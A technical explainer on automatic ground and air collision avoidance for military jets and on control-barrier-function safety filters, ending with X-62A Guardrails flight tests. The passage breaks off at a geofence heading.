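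The US Navy tested for nuisance activations in a separate phase when it developed a similar system for the Marine Corps' older F/A-18s. One squadron made 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to check that the system stayed inactive when it should, according to NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025). Across the whole program, the team found only minor anomalies and did not change the design.

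Engineers outside these programs cannot simply copy an existing design. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) found no unclassified study with a complete design that avoids nuisance activations, stays within the aircraft's physical limits and adapts in real time.

### Pilots and aircraft saved

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its newer F-16s in September 2014. The F-35 received it in 2019, about five years earlier than the Air Force had planned in 2016. The system saved its first pilot in November 2014, during a strafing attack, and a second less than two months later, on a training flight over the Mediterranean.

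Published counts have grown since then, though some are undated. The highest comes from a conference speech by Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin in Israel, quoted in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The lower of the undated counts comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

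| Date of count | Source | Aircraft | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Air & Space Forces Magazine | not given | 4 |
| After July 2020 | Air Force Research Laboratory | 10 | 11 |
| Undated | Air Force Research Laboratory | 11 | 12 |
| Undated | Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |
| December 2, 2026 | Galaor, in NEWSru.co.il | 12 | at least 13 |

The figures probably differ because some pages are older than others. Each full count has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the F-16s was a two-seater. All the aircraft in Lockheed Martin's count are F-16s, so these figures do not show how well the system works on the F-35.

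The system saved eleven pilots in its first six years, to July 2020, but the published total has risen by only two in the six years since. Saves may have become rarer, or the total may be out of date.

AFRL and Lockheed Martin each publish a count of saves without defining a save alongside it. An activation alone doesn't qualify, because the pilot might have been about to pull up. Hobbs and colleagues list recording every activation among the system's requirements, so investigators have data, but they still have to judge what would have happened if the system had not activated.

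That judgment is easy in the case of the student pilot who lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. He did not respond to a cockpit warning to pull up or to his instructor, who was watching from another F-16 and ordered him three times by radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call. According to Lockheed Martin, the pilot regained consciousness during the maneuver and pulled harder. The Air Force has released his head-up display video, so anyone can check this sequence.

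The strafing pilot's case is less certain because he was conscious. He added his own pull to the automatic one and reached 7 g. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives two heights for his recovery, just over 500 feet and 1,680 feet, and reports that the system alone would have leveled out about 1,300 feet below the second figure. A difference that large suggests a fast, steep dive, since pulling 7 g instead of 5 g would save about 1,250 feet in the steepest and fastest dive in the table above. The pilot had the strength and awareness to recover, but whether he would have started in time without the system is a matter of judgment.

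Accident figures do not depend on such judgments. According to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s with Auto GCAS had no controlled flight into terrain in at least the first eight years. The whole F-16 fleet had more than two such accidents a year from 1992 to 2004. The comparison is rough, because the fleet has shrunk and not every F-16 has the system, but a fall from more than two a year to none is hard to explain by chance. The saves also match the Air Force's 2012 forecast that Auto GCAS would save 14 F-16s and 10 people over the rest of the type's service life.

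### Crashes it did not prevent

Two F-16 pilots crashed in the last two months of 2014, while the Air Force was still installing Auto GCAS. Matthew LaCourse, a contract pilot, became disoriented over the Gulf of Mexico on November 6. Captain William Dubois lost his bearings on a landing approach in the Middle East on December 1. The pilot whom Auto GCAS saved over the Mediterranean had known both men, and wrote to AFRL that the system might have prevented both crashes. That is less clear for Dubois, because the system would have been in standby if his landing gear was already down.

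AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 fatalities caused by controlled flight into terrain. Griffin and colleagues claim more narrowly that flight tests showed the system would have prevented all past F-16 accidents of this type that happened with the landing gear up.

The system is not designed to prevent other kinds of crashes. Greet (2026) reported in *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* that a Texas Air National Guard F-16 crashed near a residential area in Michigan in September 2026, after radio traffic about a possible bird strike, and that the pilot ejected. If a bird did disable the engine, an automatic pull-up could have traded speed for some height but could not have kept the aircraft flying.

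Many military aircraft still have no automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS). In October 2024 a Navy EA-18G, an electronic warfare jet, flew into terrain near Mount Rainier in Washington State, killing both people on board. EA-18Gs had a system that warned of terrain but could not pull the aircraft up. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy now says automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. The Navy planned to start installing Auto GCAS on the Marine Corps' older F/A-18s in early 2026. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the Navy will also install it on its newer F/A-18s and EA-18Gs. In December 2026 Galaor announced a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to equip Israel's F-16s with such a system.

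Older aircraft are harder to equip with Auto GCAS. Newer F-16s need only a software update, but about 1,400 early ones, some 1,000 of them in foreign air forces, had analog flight control computers with no software to change. Engineers added a digital processor card to a spare slot in each of the computer's four redundant branches. The cards add the recovery commands to the pilot's stick and pedal signals before these reach the original circuits. The circuits that keep the aircraft stable are unchanged, which avoids most of the work of recertifying them.

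The F-22 has a simpler system. It uses the same recovery maneuvers but pulls up at a preset altitude instead of scanning a terrain map. That altitude has to be above the highest ground in the area, so the pilot cannot fly low in the valleys.

### Avoiding other aircraft

A terrain map loaded before takeoff does not include other aircraft. Collisions between aircraft account for about a quarter of F-16 losses, and most happen in training, when pilots practice close combat. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed a second system to prevent these collisions, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS). It also acts only at the last moment, so that pilots can keep training at close range.

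Unlike the ground, another aircraft can move, and its own filter may maneuver it, so whether one aircraft's maneuver is safe depends on what the other does. Suppose two F-16s are flying head-on at the same height. If one climbs and the other holds its course, they miss each other, but if both climb in the same way, they can still collide.

Auto ACAS can choose from nine maneuvers. Seven are different combinations of a roll and a pull. Another pushes the nose down to pass below the other aircraft, and the last locks the controls so that the aircraft holds its course until the danger is over. Two aircraft therefore have 81 possible pairs of maneuvers. In outline, they need a pair (i, j) for which

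d_ij(t) ≥ d_min throughout the maneuver

where d_ij(t) is the predicted distance between them and d_min the smallest distance allowed. Hobbs and colleagues use 30 meters in an example with two aircraft in formation. Both aircraft must also choose the same pair, so their computers exchange data continuously over a radio link and settle on one before either aircraft moves. The data must be fresh. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 200 meters per second each cover 40 meters of the gap between them in a tenth of a second.

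The link also limits which collisions the system can prevent. In July 2015, an F-16 on a training flight hit a civilian Cessna, killing both people in the Cessna. A light aircraft without the link could not have helped choose the maneuvers.

An aircraft with separate systems for avoiding the ground and other aircraft could receive conflicting commands. For example, a pull-up that avoids a hill can lead into an aircraft above. AFRL combined the two systems in the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which checks each maneuver against both the terrain and the other aircraft. Two aircraft with nine maneuvers each have 81 possible pairs, and at low altitude the terrain rules out some of them. Researchers have since extended the approach to several aircraft at once and to fixed obstacles such as no-fly zones, according to Singletary and colleagues. A third aircraft with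 nine maneuvers raises the number of combinations to 729.

Auto ICAS worked in flight tests on the F-16 in 2017, but AFRL could not put it into service. The data link used in the tests was unsuitable for operational use, and no other available link was both fast enough and encrypted. AFRL and the United Kingdom planned F-35 flight tests for the summer of 2022, but Kevin Price, a former F-16 pilot at AFRL, expected the same problem on the F-35. The Pentagon has projected that Auto ICAS would save 18 aircraft and 8 pilots across the F-16 and F-35 by 2040. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article written for AFRL in September 2024, described both Auto ACAS and Auto ICAS as developed but did not mention any aircraft using them in service.

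## Filters that adjust commands continuously

Auto GCAS either passes the pilot's command or replaces it, so its software only has to determine whether the aircraft can still recover. A filter that changes commands gradually also needs to measure how far the aircraft is from a limit. Control engineers write this margin as a function h(x), where the state x lists the quantities that describe the aircraft's motion, such as altitude, pitch angle and roll rate. The margin is positive inside the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For an altitude ceiling, h can be the distance below the ceiling.

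### Why being within the limits is not enough

Suppose an aircraft is 20 feet below its ceiling and climbing at 50 feet per second. If the pilot pushes forward as hard as a lower load factor limit of 0.2 g allows, the aircraft accelerates downward at 0.8 g, or about 26 feet per second squared. Stopping a climb at speed v takes a height of v²/(2a), where a is the downward acceleration. This is about 49 feet here, so the aircraft will go through the ceiling whatever the pilot does. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet crashed but cannot stop in time.

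The aircraft and the car are both within their limits but outside the safe set, because neither can stay within them. If d is the distance below the ceiling, the aircraft is within its limit when d ≥ 0. It is in the safe set when

d ≥ v²/(2a) if it is climbing, and d ≥ 0 otherwise.

This formula assumes that the load factor changes instantly. A real aircraft needs a little more room.

The formal definition of safety uses a property called forward invariance. A set S is forward invariant under a given control rule if an aircraft that starts in S never leaves it:

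x(0) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0

Whether a set is forward invariant depends on the control rule. The safe set for the ceiling is forward invariant if a filter commands full nose-down at the edge of the set, but not if the pilot is free to keep climbing. A set is control invariant if at least one rule that the aircraft can carry out makes it forward invariant. The largest control invariant set within the limits is the largest possible safe set. Once the aircraft is outside it, no filter can prevent a violation. A filter that uses a smaller set is still safe, but it intervenes earlier than it has to.

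### Why the largest safe set is hard to compute

The ceiling example has only two variables, so its safe set can be written in one line. The general method is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It gives each state a value, the smallest margin the aircraft would reach from there if it used its controls as well as possible. The states with a value of zero or more make up the largest safe set. The values satisfy a partial differential equation, which computers usually solve on a grid of states.

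The size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. In wings-level flight, the altitude, pitch angle and load factor are enough to describe how altitude changes. A grid with 100 points for each variable has a million points. The full model that Singletary and colleagues used for the X-62A has eight variables (three angles, three position coordinates, the roll rate and the load factor). At 100 points per variable, its grid has 10¹⁶ points, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 80 million gigabytes. Adding a second aircraft with eight variables of its own would raise the number of points to 10³².

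Engineers call this the "curse of dimensionality". Faster solvers have helped, but according to Singletary and colleagues, the problem still rules out the method for systems with many variables. Other ways of calculating a safe set in advance also scale badly, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the result may be much smaller than the largest safe set.

### Testing only the present state

Auto GCAS avoids this problem by simulating a recovery from the current state alone. The backup-set method turns the result of such a simulation into a number.

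The designer supplies a recovery maneuver and a small "backup set" of states in which the aircraft can safely continue that maneuver forever. Let φ(t) be the predicted state t seconds into a recovery that starts now, T the length of the simulation, and h_b a margin that is positive inside the backup set. The filter calculates

h_I(x) = min{ smallest h(φ(t)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, h_b(φ(T)) }

The first term is the smallest margin during the recovery. The second tests whether the recovery ends in the backup set. Without the second term, an aircraft flying straight at a boundary ten seconds away would pass a five-second simulation.

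If h_I ≥ 0, the aircraft can reach the backup set without breaking a limit and then stay there. The same is true at every later point of the recovery, so the states with h_I ≥ 0 form a control invariant set. The filter can therefore use this set without calculating its boundary.

A car's backup set can consist of states in which it has stopped. An airplane cannot stop, but it can circle. In their simulation of an aircraft near a geofence, an invisible boundary that it must not cross, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, use steady level turns whose circles stay clear of the fence. The radius of such a turn is

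R = V²/(g · tan φ)

where V is the speed and φ here is the bank angle. At their speed of 200 meters per second and a bank of 45 degrees, R is about 4.1 kilometers. An aircraft flying straight at the fence has to begin turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. With a 60-degree bank the radius would be 2.4 kilometers. A gentle recovery maneuver therefore gives a smaller safe set and an earlier intervention.

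The simulation checks the predicted path only at separate points. At 200 meters per second, checks a tenth of a second apart leave 20-meter gaps, and the path could cross a limit in one of them. Designers can use shorter time steps or tighten the limit enough to cover the gaps.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that untrusted software, even a neural network, can propose the recovery, as long as the filter checks each proposal and stores the last one that passed. If the network then fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the stored one to the backup set.

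### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

To keep an aircraft in the set where h ≥ 0, it is enough in principle to stop h from decreasing when it reaches zero. In practice, a computer that updates its commands at intervals will almost never catch the aircraft exactly at that edge. A control barrier function (CBF) provides a condition that applies everywhere in the set:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

Here α is a positive rate that the designer chooses, not the angle of attack. The margin may shrink quickly when it is large, slowly when it is small, and not at all when it is zero. If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least h(0)·e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. The function h is a CBF if, for every state in the set, at least one available command satisfies the condition. Designers can also replace α·h with another function that is zero at the limit and rises with h.

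The filter then has to work out which commands satisfy the condition. Most models of aircraft motion used for this purpose have the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the command u affects it. The margin then changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u

where the gradient ∇h lists how strongly h depends on each state variable. Because u appears only to the first power, the condition divides the possible commands along a straight boundary, with allowed commands on one side. The filter chooses the allowed command nearest to the requested one:

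minimize ‖u − u_des‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −α·h(x)

This is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. With only one constraint and no other limits on the command, it has an exact solution:

u_act = u_des + max(0, −A/‖B‖²) · Bᵀ

where B = ∇h·g(x), and A is dh/dt under the requested command plus α·h. If A is positive or zero, the request already satisfies the condition and passes unchanged. If A is negative, the filter moves the command by the smallest amount that satisfies it.

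Take the altitude ceiling again, and suppose for simplicity that the pilot commands the climb rate directly. The margin h is the distance below the ceiling and shrinks at the climb rate, so the condition becomes

climb rate ≤ α · h

With α = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 200 feet below the ceiling may climb at up to 20 feet per second. If the pilot requests 50 feet per second, then A = −50 + 20 = −30 and B = −1, so the filter subtracts 30 feet per second, leaving 20. It would not change a request to climb at 15 feet per second or to descend.

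This filter starts to limit a climb of 50 feet per second at 500 feet below the ceiling, ten times the distance the aircraft needs to level off. A larger α delays the intervention but makes it harsher. At α = 0.5, the filter intervenes 100 feet below the ceiling, and the climb rate must then fall at 25 feet per second squared, nearly all of the 26 available at 0.2 g. At α = 1, it intervenes at 50 feet and requires 50 feet per second squared, about twice what the aircraft can do, so the aircraft would break the condition even though the formula gives an answer.

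### Simulated collision avoidance and geofencing

Pilots and autopilots actually command a load factor or a pitch rate, not a climb rate. The rate of change of a position margin therefore does not contain the command, and the filter has nothing to adjust. One remedy is an extended function that includes how fast the aircraft is approaching the limit:

h_e = h + (1/γ) · dh/dt

where γ is another rate that the designer chooses. For the ceiling, h_e is the distance below it minus the climb rate divided by γ. The filter can control this function because a command that changes the flight path changes the climb rate.

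In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024) tested this remedy and two alternatives in simulation. Their model had seven state variables and three commands, for forward acceleration, roll rate and pitch rate. They weighted the commands differently in the quadratic program because roll rate and acceleration have different units.

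The aircraft had to stay clear of another aircraft and of two geofence boundaries. The filter could have used the smallest of the three margins at each moment, but that function has a sharp corner wherever one limit takes over from another, and a corner has no gradient. They merged the margins smoothly instead:

h = −(1/κ) · ln(e^(−κh₁) + e^(−κh₂) + e^(−κh₃))

The result is never larger than the smallest margin, so the merged limit is safe. The result can be smaller than that margin by up to ln(3)/κ, which is about 157 meters for their κ of 0.007 per meter. In return, the filter has a single constraint and can use the exact solution. Merging does not guarantee that the limits are compatible, since the only way around another aircraft might lead across the fence. According to Molnar and colleagues, the general conditions under which a merged function is a valid CBF are still an open problem.

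With the extended function, the simulated aircraft avoided the other aircraft by speeding up and climbing. It did not turn, although turning was allowed. At a vertical geofence, the same filter slowed the aircraft and commanded it to stop in front of the fence, which satisfies the filter's mathematical condition but is impossible for an airplane. An airplane has to bank to turn, but the extended function depends on velocity and not on bank angle, so the roll command did not appear in the condition and the filter could not use it.

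The second design used a technique called backstepping. It first calculates the turn rate that would keep the aircraft safe, then subtracts a penalty from the margin. The penalty grows with the difference between the safe turn rate and the actual one. Since the actual turn rate depends on the bank angle, the filter can now use the roll command. In a combined test, the aircraft accelerated, climbed and turned left to avoid the other aircraft, then turned right and flew along the fence.

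The third design calculates a safe velocity from the aircraft's position, without using the aircraft model. The existing flight controller then steers the aircraft to match that velocity. The guarantee holds only if the controller corrects velocity errors faster than the filter lets the margin shrink. This design also passed the combined test, but it used larger control inputs than backstepping.

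The filter in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) changes the requested motion before it reaches the control law, leaving the existing controller intact. According to the paper, a filter that changes the signals to the control surfaces can upset a tuned and certified control law. Many control laws add up the error between the requested and the actual motion over time. If a filter blocks the correction, this sum keeps growing and can cause a large overshoot afterwards.

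Molnar and colleagues then tested the backstepping filter on a more detailed model of the X-62A, built from flight-test data. A neural network flew the simulated aircraft towards another aircraft, and the filter changed the network's commands enough to avoid a collision. The simulator would have stopped if the aircraft had exceeded limits on, for example, angle of attack, load factor or control-surface movement. The filter did not enforce those limits, so the researchers tuned its parameters until the aircraft stayed within them. The result therefore shows that the filter can work on a realistic model, but not that it always will.

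### Staying within the limits of the controls

A filter can lose its guarantee if it commands more than the controls can deliver. Clamping its output does not restore the guarantee, because the clamped command may no longer satisfy the CBF condition.

A better margin function solves the problem for the altitude ceiling. Instead of the distance d, the filter can use

h = d − v²/(2a)

which is the distance that would remain after the hardest possible level-off. A full push now always satisfies the condition, so the filter never demands more than the aircraft can do. With α = 1 per second, a pilot climbing at 50 feet per second can hold that rate until about 99 feet below the ceiling. The simpler filter with α = 0.1 started to intervene at 500 feet.

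This function comes from the exact safe set, which is rarely available for a full aircraft model. Backup CBFs instead use the simulated recovery, applying the condition to every point along the predicted path and to the backup set at its end. With suitable functions in place of α·h, the recovery command satisfies all these constraints, so the quadratic program always has a solution within the control limits.

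The drawback is that the filter has to calculate how its current command would change each point on the predicted path. For an aircraft with n state variables, tracking how each variable's later value depends on the current value of every variable takes n² equations, in addition to the n that predict the path. With eight variables, the filter has to solve 72 equations at every update before it can set up the quadratic program. Van Wijk and colleagues note that this may be too much calculation for aircraft computers, and that certification rules may exclude software that solves a large optimization problem in flight.

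Linear models are easier to handle. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) presents a filter whose recovery brings the aircraft to a steady flight condition in exactly T seconds with the least possible control effort. The backup set is then just that one condition, so the designer doesn't have to find a larger set. The filter also updates the target condition as the aircraft moves, so it doesn't keep pulling the aircraft back to where it started.

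They simulated this filter on a linear model of an F-16 with five state variables, raising the nose from 2 to 9 degrees to enter a steady climb. Every version kept the aircraft within its limits. The aircraft settled into the climb more slowly than with an earlier backup CBF when T was 0.05 seconds, and faster once T exceeded 0.2 seconds, but raising T further brought little improvement. The average calculation time rose from 10.8 milliseconds at T = 0.05 to 14.5 at T = 0.5, compared with 6.5 for the earlier design. The longest calculation took 21.8 milliseconds, which would limit the filter to about 45 updates per second on the same computer. A linear model is accurate only near the flight condition it was derived for, so a filter for the whole flight envelope would need more than one such model.

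All these filters also assume that the aircraft's state is known exactly. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) extends the guarantee to cases where the state is only estimated and the controls have limits.

### Blending the pilot's command with the recovery

The filter that Singletary and colleagues installed on the X-62A does not solve an optimization problem. It mixes the pilot's command with the recovery command:

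u_act = (1 − λ) · u_des + λ · u_rec

λ = exp(−β · max(0, h_I))

The value of λ is the recovery maneuver's share of the command. It is close to 0 when the margin h_I is large and reaches 1 when the margin is zero. The designer chooses β, which sets how quickly the pilot's share falls as the aircraft approaches the limit.

This rule keeps the aircraft in the safe set because the aircraft can leave only through the set's edge, where h_I = 0. There λ is 1, so the aircraft flies the recovery maneuver, which is safe from every state in the set. Singletary and colleagues prove the result for any λ that equals 1 at the edge and varies continuously. As with all these filters, the proof applies to the model, and the real aircraft may differ from it.

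Blending also keeps the command within the control limits. If the pilot's command and the recovery command both lie between 0.2 and 4 g, any mixture of them does too.

The filter needs no gradients because it does not predict how a command will change the margin. It simulates one recovery, gets h_I from the result and calculates λ. For the eight-variable model, this takes 8 equations instead of 72. The margin can also have sharp corners, so the designer can combine several limits by taking the smallest margin, without the smoothing that Molnar and colleagues needed.

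In the ceiling example, if the recovery is level flight (a climb rate of zero) and the aircraft can level off immediately, h_I is the distance below the ceiling. With β = 0.005 per foot, an aircraft 200 feet below the ceiling has λ = e^(−1), or about 0.37. A pilot who asks to climb at 50 feet per second gets 63 percent of that, or about 32 feet per second, whereas the CBF filter allowed 20.

The table gives the climb rates, in feet per second, that each type of filter allows at different distances when the pilot keeps asking for 50. The switching filter does not intervene until the aircraft needs all the remaining height to level off at 0.2 g.

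| Distance below ceiling | Switching | CBF, α = 0.1 per second | Blending, β = 0.005 per foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 50 | 50 | 49.7 |
| 500 ft | 50 | 50 | 45.9 |
| 200 ft | 50 | 20 | 31.6 |
| 100 ft | 50 | 10 | 19.7 |
| 50 ft | 50 | 5 | 11.1 |
| 20 ft | recovery under way | 2 | 4.8 |

With β at about 0.0026, the blending filter would also allow 20 feet per second at 200 feet, so it is not inherently more permissive than the CBF filter. The more important difference is how each filter responds to other requests. If the pilot asks for 10 feet per second at 200 feet, the CBF filter passes the command unchanged, but blending reduces it to about 6. If the pilot asks for 100, the CBF filter still allows only 20, while blending allows 63. Blending weakens harmless commands, and a pilot can partly overcome the reduction by asking for more.

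### How the pilot regains control

The recovery share λ depends on the aircraft's state, not on the pilot's command. Suppose the pilot has climbed to 20 feet below the ceiling and then commands a descent at 50 feet per second. The CBF filter passes this command immediately because a descent increases the margin. In the blending filter, λ is still 0.90, so the aircraft begins to descend at only about 5 feet per second.

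The pilot's share grows as the aircraft moves away from the ceiling. Under the blending rule, the aircraft takes about 11 seconds to descend from 20 to 200 feet below the ceiling, compared with 3.6 seconds without a filter. A designer can shorten this delay with a recovery maneuver that descends instead of leveling off. A larger β would also return control to the pilot sooner, but it would let the aircraft approach the ceiling faster.

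### Oscillation at the limit

In the ceiling example, the aircraft approaches the ceiling smoothly because its climb rate changes instantly. When an aircraft takes time to respond, blending can make it oscillate. Close to the limit, the recovery command dominates and pushes the aircraft away. The margin grows, λ falls, and the pilot's command takes the aircraft back towards the limit. By the time λ has risen again, the aircraft is moving too fast for a gentle correction, and the cycle repeats.

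Van Wijk and colleagues show this first with a simple vehicle whose primary controller always accelerates towards a boundary and whose recovery controller always brakes. They then compare three filters on the eight-variable aircraft model, with a primary controller that steers towards a point far beyond a geofence. All three filters kept the aircraft from crossing the fence. The backup CBF filter guided it smoothly along the fence. The blending filter's λ swung between 0 and 1 and the aircraft rolled back and forth, which they describe as highly undesirable for stable flight.

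The obvious remedies for oscillation reduce the pilot's control. Singletary and colleagues, who saw milder oscillations in their flight tests, write that they could have given the recovery maneuver a larger share of the command near the limit or made the maneuver more aggressive. They did neither because they wanted the pilot to keep enough authority near the limit.

The third filter in the comparison was van Wijk and colleagues' own, which they call optimal interpolation. It also mixes the requested command with the recovery command, but it calculates the smallest recovery share that satisfies the CBF conditions along the predicted path. Each condition has the form A_i + B_i·λ ≥ 0, so the smallest share is

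λ = max(0, largest value of −A_i/B_i among the conditions with B_i > 0)

This requires no optimization software. The filter only has to track how the path would change under two commands, the pilot's and the recovery's, which reduces the 72 equations to 24. In the simulation, the filter removed the oscillations. Its λ also depends on the pilot's command, so it can return control as soon as the pilot turns away.

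Optimal interpolation can only choose commands on the line between the pilot's request and the recovery. If the recovery is a left turn, for instance, the filter cannot choose a slight climb instead, even if that would have been enough. The full quadratic program can find such alternatives because it searches all available commands. Van Wijk and colleagues considered using a separate share for each command, so that the filter could change the roll rate without changing the load factor, but that version has no simple exact solution and would again need an optimization program in flight.

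### Choosing between the methods

The table compares a filter that switches, one that solves a quadratic program with backup CBFs, and one that blends. The equation counts are for the eight-variable aircraft model.

| | Switching | Optimization | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Sudden change; can chatter | Gradual | Gradual, but can oscillate at the limit |
| Calculation | 8 equations | 72 equations and a quadratic program | 8 equations |
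| Conservatism | Can wait until the last safe moment | Earlier, depending on α | Small changes far from the limit and larger ones near it; a larger β reduces them |
| Pilot's authority | Full, then none during the recovery | Full for commands that satisfy the condition | A share of every command |

Hobbs and colleagues compared switching and optimizing filters by simulating a simple vehicle that accelerated towards a wall, with the filter updating ten times per second. They ran each type of filter once with a safe set calculated in advance and once with simulated recoveries. All four versions kept the vehicle in roughly the same region. The switching filters jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while the optimizing ones eased off gradually and intervened slightly earlier because of the α term. The test was limited to one vehicle and one maneuver, but the result agrees with the mathematics.

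A switching filter's sudden takeover is acceptable for ground collision avoidance because it happens rarely, and an earlier, gentler intervention would interfere with low flying. But a pilot may want to fly along a ceiling or geofence for minutes. A switching filter would then repeatedly take and return control, or keep it longer than necessary.

Of the two gradual methods, optimization is better for the pilot because it leaves safe commands unchanged and returns control immediately. The extra computation it needs depends strongly on the problem. A single limit on a simple model has an exact solution that takes a few multiplications, and optimization requires the 72 equations only when limited controls are combined with a detailed model. In that case, blending suits a small computer if the designers can keep the oscillations acceptable to the pilot. Optimal interpolation would avoid most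 of this compromise, but van Wijk and colleagues have tested it only in simulation.

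## Flight tests of a blending filter on an F-16

Blending filters flew on small drones before they flew on the F-16. In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) confined a piloted drone to a virtual box. The pilot could fly freely inside the box at more than 100 km/h, but the filter slowed and stopped the drone before it crossed a wall. The filter ran on a 10-gram microcontroller that could not solve the quadratic program of a backup CBF in real time.

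The drone's recovery maneuver was to stop some distance inside the wall. An earlier version, which the team had tried only in simulation, tended to get stuck near the edge of the safe set after a large disturbance or an error in the model. The pilot has no share of the command at the edge, so can't move a drone that has merely stopped there. Backing the drone away from the wall returns some control to the pilot.

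Singletary and colleagues also compared blending with a backup CBF on a simulated inverted pendulum. When they tuned both to allow a fast approach to the limit, only the CBF filter oscillated there. Van Wijk and colleagues later found the reverse with a simulated vehicle that could only speed up or brake along a straight line, so oscillation evidently depends on the vehicle and tuning as well as the type of filter. A second drone paper, *Safe Drone Flight with Time-Varying Backup Controllers* (Singletary, Swann and colleagues, 2022), introduced recovery maneuvers that change over time. These gave the pilot more freedom, and the team also tested them on two drones, each with its own filter.

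### The aircraft model and the recovery turn

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues then adapted the method to the X-62A, working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base. They completed 14 test points in several flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot flew all of them and was often told to try to break the limits.

The aircraft already had safety trips, which disconnect an experimental controller and hand control to a safety pilot when the aircraft approaches a limit. The trips date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. The Guardrails filter was meant to intervene before the aircraft came close enough to a limit to activate them.

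Guardrails predicts the aircraft's path with the eight-variable model introduced earlier. If φ is the roll angle, θ the pitch angle, ψ the heading, P the roll rate, N the load factor, V the airspeed and g the acceleration due to gravity, the angles change as follows:

dφ/dt = P + (N·g/V) · sin φ · tan θ

dθ/dt = (g/V) · (N cos φ − cos θ)

dψ/dt = N·g·sin φ / (V cos θ)

The position follows from the speed, pitch and heading. The filter controls only the roll rate and the load factor, and the model assumes that each follows its command with a simple lag:

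dP/dt = (u_P − P)/τ_P and dN/dt = (u_N − N)/τ_N

where u_P and u_N are the commands and τ_P and τ_N the lag times. The model treats the aircraft as a point that flies exactly where its nose points, at constant speed and in still air.

The recovery maneuver is a level 180-degree turn, left or right, whichever is shorter. Turning takes the aircraft away from the geofence, and holding altitude keeps it between the floor and the ceiling, so one maneuver covers all the position limits. The team tuned the turn in simulation and adjusted it after pilots commented on how it felt.

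The steepest bank that the team reports is 75 degrees. A level turn at that angle requires a load factor of 1/cos 75°, or about 3.9 g. The filter's limit was 4 g, which a level turn reaches at 75.5 degrees.

The table shows how the bank angle affects the turn at an assumed speed of 200 meters per second. The last column gives the upward acceleration still available if the aircraft pulls the full 4 g without reducing its bank.

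| Bank | Load factor in level turn | Turn radius | Time for 180 degrees | Upward acceleration left at 4 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 1.4 g | 4.1 km | 64 s | 1.8 g |
| 60° | 2.0 g | 2.4 km | 37 s | 1.0 g |
| 70° | 2.9 g | 1.5 km | 23 s | 0.4 g |
| 75° | 3.9 g | 1.1 km | 17 s | 0.04 g |

A steep turn lets the filter intervene later at the fence, but it leaves almost no lift to stop a descent. An aircraft sinking towards the floor in a 75-degree bank has to roll towards level before it can pull up. Beyond 90 degrees the recovery does not work, because the lift points partly downward. The designers assumed that the aircraft would be upright when the filter intervened.

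### Load factor and altitude

In the load factor test, the filter did no blending and simply capped the command. In the model that is enough, because a simple lag never overshoots. If the aircraft starts at 1 g and the command stays at 4 g, then

N(t) = 4 − 3e^(−t/τ_N)

which approaches 4 g from below. The real aircraft went past the limit by a fraction of a g because its response is more complicated than a simple lag. A lower cap would have solved this. For an overshoot of 0.3 g, for example, the designers could have capped the command at 3.7 g. They could also have modeled the actuators in more detail, but they preferred to keep the design simple. The same small overshoots appeared in later tests. The paper nevertheless reports a 100 percent success rate, so success on a test point did not require the measured load factor to stay strictly within its limits.

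For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet, and the aircraft started just under 21,000 feet. They wanted the filter to hold both limits without abrupt changes in load factor, restrict only movement towards a limit, and always leave the pilot some control.

The pilot climbed and kept trying to fly through the ceiling. The filter reduced the load factor command, and the aircraft stayed below 22,700 feet. After about 100 seconds the pilot lowered the nose, and λ, the recovery maneuver's share of the command, fell quickly to zero. Blending can be slow to return control, but a fast jet can move well away from the limit within seconds. At 200 meters per second and 10 degrees nose-down, it descends 114 feet every second.

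The pilot then did the same at the floor, and the aircraft stayed above it. But while the pilot kept pushing, from about 250 to 300 seconds into the test, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The filter had also begun to intervene relatively far above the floor.

λ stayed below 1 throughout, which the team counts as proof that the pilot always had partial control. This is a weak test of authority. At λ = 0.95, a pilot who asks for 4 g more than the recovery maneuver would use gets only 0.2 g more.

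### The geofence

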